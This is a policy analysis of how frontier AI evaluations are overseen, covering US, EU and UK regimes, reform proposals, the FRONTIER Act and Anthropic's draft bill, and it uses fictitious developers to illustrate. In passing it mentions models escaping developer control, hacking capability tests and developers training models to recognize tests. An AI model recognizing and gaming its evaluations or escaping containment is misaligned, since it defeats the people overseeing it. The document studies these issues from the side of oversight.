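Suppose Northfield has trained Osprey with more than 10^26 operations, earns over $500 million a year and sells its models in Europe. In its published framework, Northfield promises to hold back any model that breaks into a simulated, well-defended network in more than half of its attempts. In Northfield's own tests, Osprey succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts.

Under California's law, Northfield can release Osprey as long as it publishes an honest summary. The attorney general cannot fine Northfield for choosing a generous threshold, though critics can argue that 4 successes in 10 attempts is far too many. If Osprey had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, Northfield would have to hold it back or change its framework. If it raised the threshold to 70%, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. An NSA Director who changed the classified threshold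 would not have to tell the public anything.

The AI Office could go further and decide that Northfield had not done enough to reduce the risk, even though it had kept to its own threshold. It could run its own tests on Osprey, demand stronger safeguards or restrict sales, and Northfield could challenge the decision in court. UK AISI might give Osprey a larger token budget, find that it succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts and publish the result, but it could not delay the release.

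In Washington, the NSA might find that Osprey exceeds a threshold Northfield has never seen, and officials might ask for a delay. Of these systems, only the US federal one has a threshold for a dangerous ability that the government set itself. Developers set the threshold under the European code and the state laws, and UK AISI does not set one. None of these systems has a threshold that a public authority chose and the public can read.

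### What stays closed everywhere

Requiring an evaluation by law and making its results public are separate choices, and a government could do both. EU law requires testing but does not guarantee that outsiders will see the results, while UK AISI publishes results although it has no duty to.

Some material stays closed under all of these arrangements. For good reasons, nobody has to publish the test items for the most dangerous abilities. Complete results are also rarely public. UK AISI selects what it publishes, European officials receive fuller reports than the public does, and American states mostly rely on the companies' summaries.

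The public also learns little about what happens between a bad result and a release. According to a UK government factsheet, UK AISI gives its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. For most of these, outsiders cannot check whether the developer fixed the flaw, partly fixed it or decided to accept it. Officials could publish much of this information once a flaw was fixed, without revealing any test items.

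## Proposals to make closed evaluations answerable

Almost everyone who wants to reform the American review accepts that parts of it should stay secret. They disagree about who else should see those parts, and about whether officials will open the review voluntarily or Congress has to force them. The White House could adopt some of the proposals in a week, while others need a statute.

### Publishing everything except the answers

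The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked in September for the framework's standards and structure, and left room to withhold what security requires. In practice, officials could publish a short document that names:

- the harms they test for
- the tools and token budget they give a model, and the number of tasks and attempts
- who makes each decision, and by when
- what kind of finding leads them to ask for a delay

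Officials would keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the threshold too, if they think developers would aim just below it. Under this proposal, outsiders could interpret a result, and a developer could tell whether officials had followed their own procedure. It would take some staff time and give developers a slightly better chance of training a model to recognize the test.

Officials could still move a secret threshold after seeing a score. To prevent this, they could write the threshold in a file before a round of testing, add a long random string and publish the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. When officials later release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the threshold.

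Without the random string, an outsider could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. If the string has 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities to try for each percentage. Officials would also have to publish only one hash per round; otherwise, they could prepare several files and release the most convenient one. Even then, the hash would prove that the threshold had stayed the same but wouldn't show whether it was sensible.

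The main weakness of partial disclosure is that those with something to hide choose the redactions. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) has already claimed that it could not separate a single releasable passage from 60 pages of records. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, addresses this problem for companies. Like California's SB 53, it would require developers to explain their redactions and keep the removed material for five years, but it would also require them to send officials the full version. Congress could put the White House under a similar rule and require it to send the full version to the intelligence committees.

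### Research centres as outside assessors

In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Pentagon designate federally funded research and development centers to assess the government's evaluation standards. Outside organizations run these centers for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model.

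The plan addresses the NSA Director's double role of setting and applying the threshold. If Osprey, the model from the fictitious developer Northfield, had passed only because the testers' program ran out of tokens, a Lincoln Laboratory team that reran some of the tasks with a larger token budget would probably notice.

The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Its model is FedRAMP, the programme that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, in which outside assessors check a product's security and officials then decide whether to authorize it. But FedRAMP has had delays of its own. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had reassigned nearly all its staff to clear a backlog, and then cut its final review to under 30 days. EO 14409 allows only 30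 days for the government's entire early access. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark between releases and retesting only the models close to the threshold.

A more serious problem is who pays the assessors. The Federation argues that the centres have no stake in the result because they do not depend on developers for money. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, already pays the centres and would choose which ones to use, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the NSA. They could still catch technical errors, though they might be less willing to report that the agency had set a careless threshold. Sending their findings to an inspector general or the intelligence committees as well as the NSA would help.

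The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the heads of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The criteria would be "function-based", so an organization might qualify because, for example, it protects a water supply and can keep the model secure. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, but they would also bring in many more applications, and officials would have to vet each one for security. But under EO 14409, developers choose the partners jointly with the government, so a developer could still turn down a company that met every criterion.

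### Oversight by people with clearances

Congress could require the NSA to tell the intelligence committees about every covered model and every request for a delay, including requests made by phone. Inspectors general could check past decisions against the classified record. Both changes would let people who did not choose the threshold or the scores review them, without making either public.

An audit can be useful without covering every decision. Suppose officials judged 40 models in a year and quietly moved the threshold for four of them. An inspector who examined 10 decisions at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Examining 20 would raise the chance to about 95%. The inspector would need cleared staff who understand AI testing, and the Federation's research centres could lend some.

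Officials could also publish results after a delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let a developer postpone its public report until general release if it gives the model to selected users under confidentiality for security reasons. The developer would still have to send the report to officials immediately.

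The biggest drawback of cleared oversight is that overseers cannot tell voters what they find. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting its surveillance powers. He could not explain why, and the public did not find out until two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked details of the NSA's collection of phone records.

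Congress responded in 2015 with a law that brought cleared outside lawyers into the secret surveillance court, so that it would hear a view other than the government's in important cases. The law also required officials to review the court's significant opinions for release. The model review could similarly include a cleared specialist who argues against the NSA's finding before it becomes final.

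### Reasons and an appeal for companies

Northfield would be in a much better position if officials had to explain in writing why they wanted a delay. They could state that Osprey had broken into well-defended networks but keep the test tasks secret. A panel could then hear Northfield's reply within days. Officials would also open their briefings to any developer training a model near the frontier, rather than inviting a few companies, so that newcomers were not at a disadvantage.

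Rights of this kind already exist in national security. Under a 1995 executive order, someone who is denied a security clearance normally gets as full a written explanation as security permits and can appeal to a panel of at least three people. Two of them must come from outside the security field.

Companies have won similar rights in court. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a Navy training site. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. That ruling depended on the company losing property, so it would help the target of an export directive more than a developer that had formally agreed to wait.

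An appeal would take up officials' time during a short review. Officials might also avoid appeals by relying on hints and phone calls, so the right to appeal would have to cover informal requests too. More worryingly, companies would have a reason to appeal only when officials delayed their models, which would add to the pressure on officials to be lenient unless inspectors also examined the models that passed.

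### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill on frontier AI in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to LawAI, the Republican Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had helped persuade her.

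The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, this official would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks through ordinary public rulemaking, and then review them at least once a year. Large developers would publish their frameworks, including their own risk thresholds. They would hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit.

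The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had followed its own rules. It would report to officials and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, it would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

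Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary would have emergency power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million.

This would supply the missing statute. Developers and critics could read the rules before they took effect and challenge them in court afterwards, and courts can normally review an order to suspend a model. But the bill's central standard is vague. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a better cancer drug justified a slightly higher chance of a pandemic.

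The bill's size thresholds could also exempt a dangerous model from assessment by a licensed verifier. Suppose Northfield had revenue of $600 million in each of the past three years and spent $3 billion on AI. It would count as a "large" developer and need an annual audit. But its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion would be below the $5 billion that makes a developer "very large", so it would not have to let a licensed verifier assess Osprey.

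The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI blueprint for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws before these existed, neither level of government would have working rules for a time. The FRONTIER Act is open to the same objection, because it would give the largest developers up to a year to hire a suitable verifier after the first one is licensed.

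The bill also places its transparency duties on developers, not the NSA. Without an added section on the classified benchmark and the 2026 framework, the FRONTIER Act could leave both as closed as they are now.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. After the Hugging Face break-in, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models. Neither committee appears to have voted on it. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

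The Senate is further behind. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson confirming that the draft was based on policies Anthropic had advocated since June. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

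| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Commerce sets minimum requirements by public rule; developers choose their risk thresholds | The bill fixes the level of harm that justifies blocking a model; evaluators choose how to test |
| Who evaluates | Auditors for large developers, and licensed verifiers for the largest | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
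| What the public sees | Frameworks, risk assessments and redacted audits | Frameworks, test summaries and risk reports, if the bill follows Anthropic's June proposals |
| What a court reviews | Rules and orders, after officials adopt them | Whether to block a model, before officials can do so |
| Status in December 2026 | In two House committees | Apparently not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

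Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made the June directive against the company much harder to issue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so speed might not be the main obstacle. Officials would have had to show that a way around Fable's safeguards posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the evidence they have made public would probably not have been enough. That would have prevented an unjustified shutdown if Anthropic was right about the danger, but left a dangerous model on sale if the officials were right.

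Hashim (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objecting in part that the draft sets no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The draft forbids developers from tying payment to the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, but a lenient verifier could lose its licence.

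The wording of the court's instructions is also open to objection because it favours the developer. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway in deciding whether the risk was imminent.

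Hashim also objects that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, even as the technology changed. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposals. In June, Anthropic suggested that, at least once a year, an agency review the criteria for which developers the law covers, with input from academics, civil society and industry. It also suggested that agency rules could help keep guidance current. Hashim does see some advantages in the draft over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

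Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply but objects that even a draft signals which compromises a company would accept. Cimino conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

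### Amodei's principles and the charge of capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive published a more demanding outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. He would also let the government block risky training and limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would overtake democratic ones.

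Embedded evaluators would do the most to close the gap between what developers and officials know. An evaluator inside Northfield could learn in December that Osprey can break into networks, without waiting for the company to approach the government. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with such evaluators.

Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see problems the way the company does. Bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff were too deferential to the banks.

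Amodei's essay is an outline rather than a bill, so a statute's wording would determine who writes the detailed criteria, what they must publish and what a court can review. Nobody in Congress appears to have introduced a bill based on the essay.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is reasonable, because costly rules can keep out competitors and a slowdown can preserve a leader's advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei's earlier essay on slowing down that competition was pushing companies to take risks, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

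There are also reasons to doubt the charge of capture. Anthropic's June proposals would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026), so most newcomers would be exempt. A compulsory wait would considerably hurt the company with the strongest model. It is too early to show capture because there are no rules to examine yet. Amodei also made his proposal in public, where Sacks could attack it, whereas the companies that commented on the 2026 framework did so in private.

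### Matching the proposals to the defects

| Proposal | Defect it would repair | What it would leave | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | Outsiders cannot read the procedure or interpret a result | Officials choose what to withhold | ONCD has refused to release any of the text |
| Research centres check the benchmark | The NSA judges models by its own standard without an outside check | The Pentagon pays the assessors | Apparently not adopted |
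| Published criteria for trusted partners | Nobody can tell whether officials chose partners fairly | Developers can still refuse a partner | Apparently not adopted |
| Cleared oversight | Few people outside the agencies can compare scores with the threshold | Overseers cannot tell the public | Committees and inspectors have powers, but no review is public |
| Written reasons and an appeal | A developer cannot contest a delay | Nobody appeals when a dangerous model passes | Apparently not adopted |
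| FRONTIER Act | No statute sets minimum standards or licenses verifiers | The NSA's benchmark stays secret | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Officials can stop a model without persuading a judge | Evaluators have no common standard | Under revision |
| Amodei's principles | Officials learn about a model late in its development | Evaluators may grow too close to companies | No bill |

The strongest package would combine the first five proposals in a statute alongside the FRONTIER Act's licensing system. No bill before Congress appears to do this.

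### One refusal under two systems

Suppose a company called Larkfield, with 14 employees, trains small models to detect flaws in the control software of water utilities. In January 2027 it asks to become a trusted partner for Osprey, a model that Northfield plans to give its partners on 1 March.

Under today's arrangement, Larkfield has no published criteria to meet and no application form. It writes to Northfield, which replies that the government has to agree, and then to ONCD, which does not reply. On 1 March a larger competitor starts using Osprey to scan the same utilities' systems. Larkfield does not know whether Northfield or the officials turned it down, or whether anyone considered it.

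Larkfield can request the records, but ONCD has already withheld in full 28 messages about trusted partners. A lawsuit would be difficult because Larkfield cannot point to a decision, a rule that officials broke or a right to be considered. By the time a judge looked at the case, Osprey would probably be on general sale.

Under the strongest package, Larkfield reads NIST's criteria and applies on 1 February. Protecting water supplies counts in its favour. On 10 February officials refuse and explain in writing that Larkfield cannot record which of its employees use the model. Larkfield could rent a secure system that keeps such records and apply again, or it could appeal to a panel with members from outside the security agencies, arguing that its existing records are good enough.

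If the panel overturns the refusal by 24 February, Larkfield gets Osprey on the same day as its competitor. If the panel upholds the refusal, Larkfield can ask a court to check whether officials followed their published criteria, and the judge can read any classified reasons in private. A ruling would probably come too late for Osprey but could help Larkfield with the next model. An inspector general could also compare Larkfield's case with others to see whether officials had accepted similar records from larger companies.

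None of these proposals would force a developer to share an unreleased model with every qualified applicant, so Northfield could still turn Larkfield down for commercial reasons. Larkfield would at least know that the government had approved it, and could try to persuade Northfield or apply to another developer.
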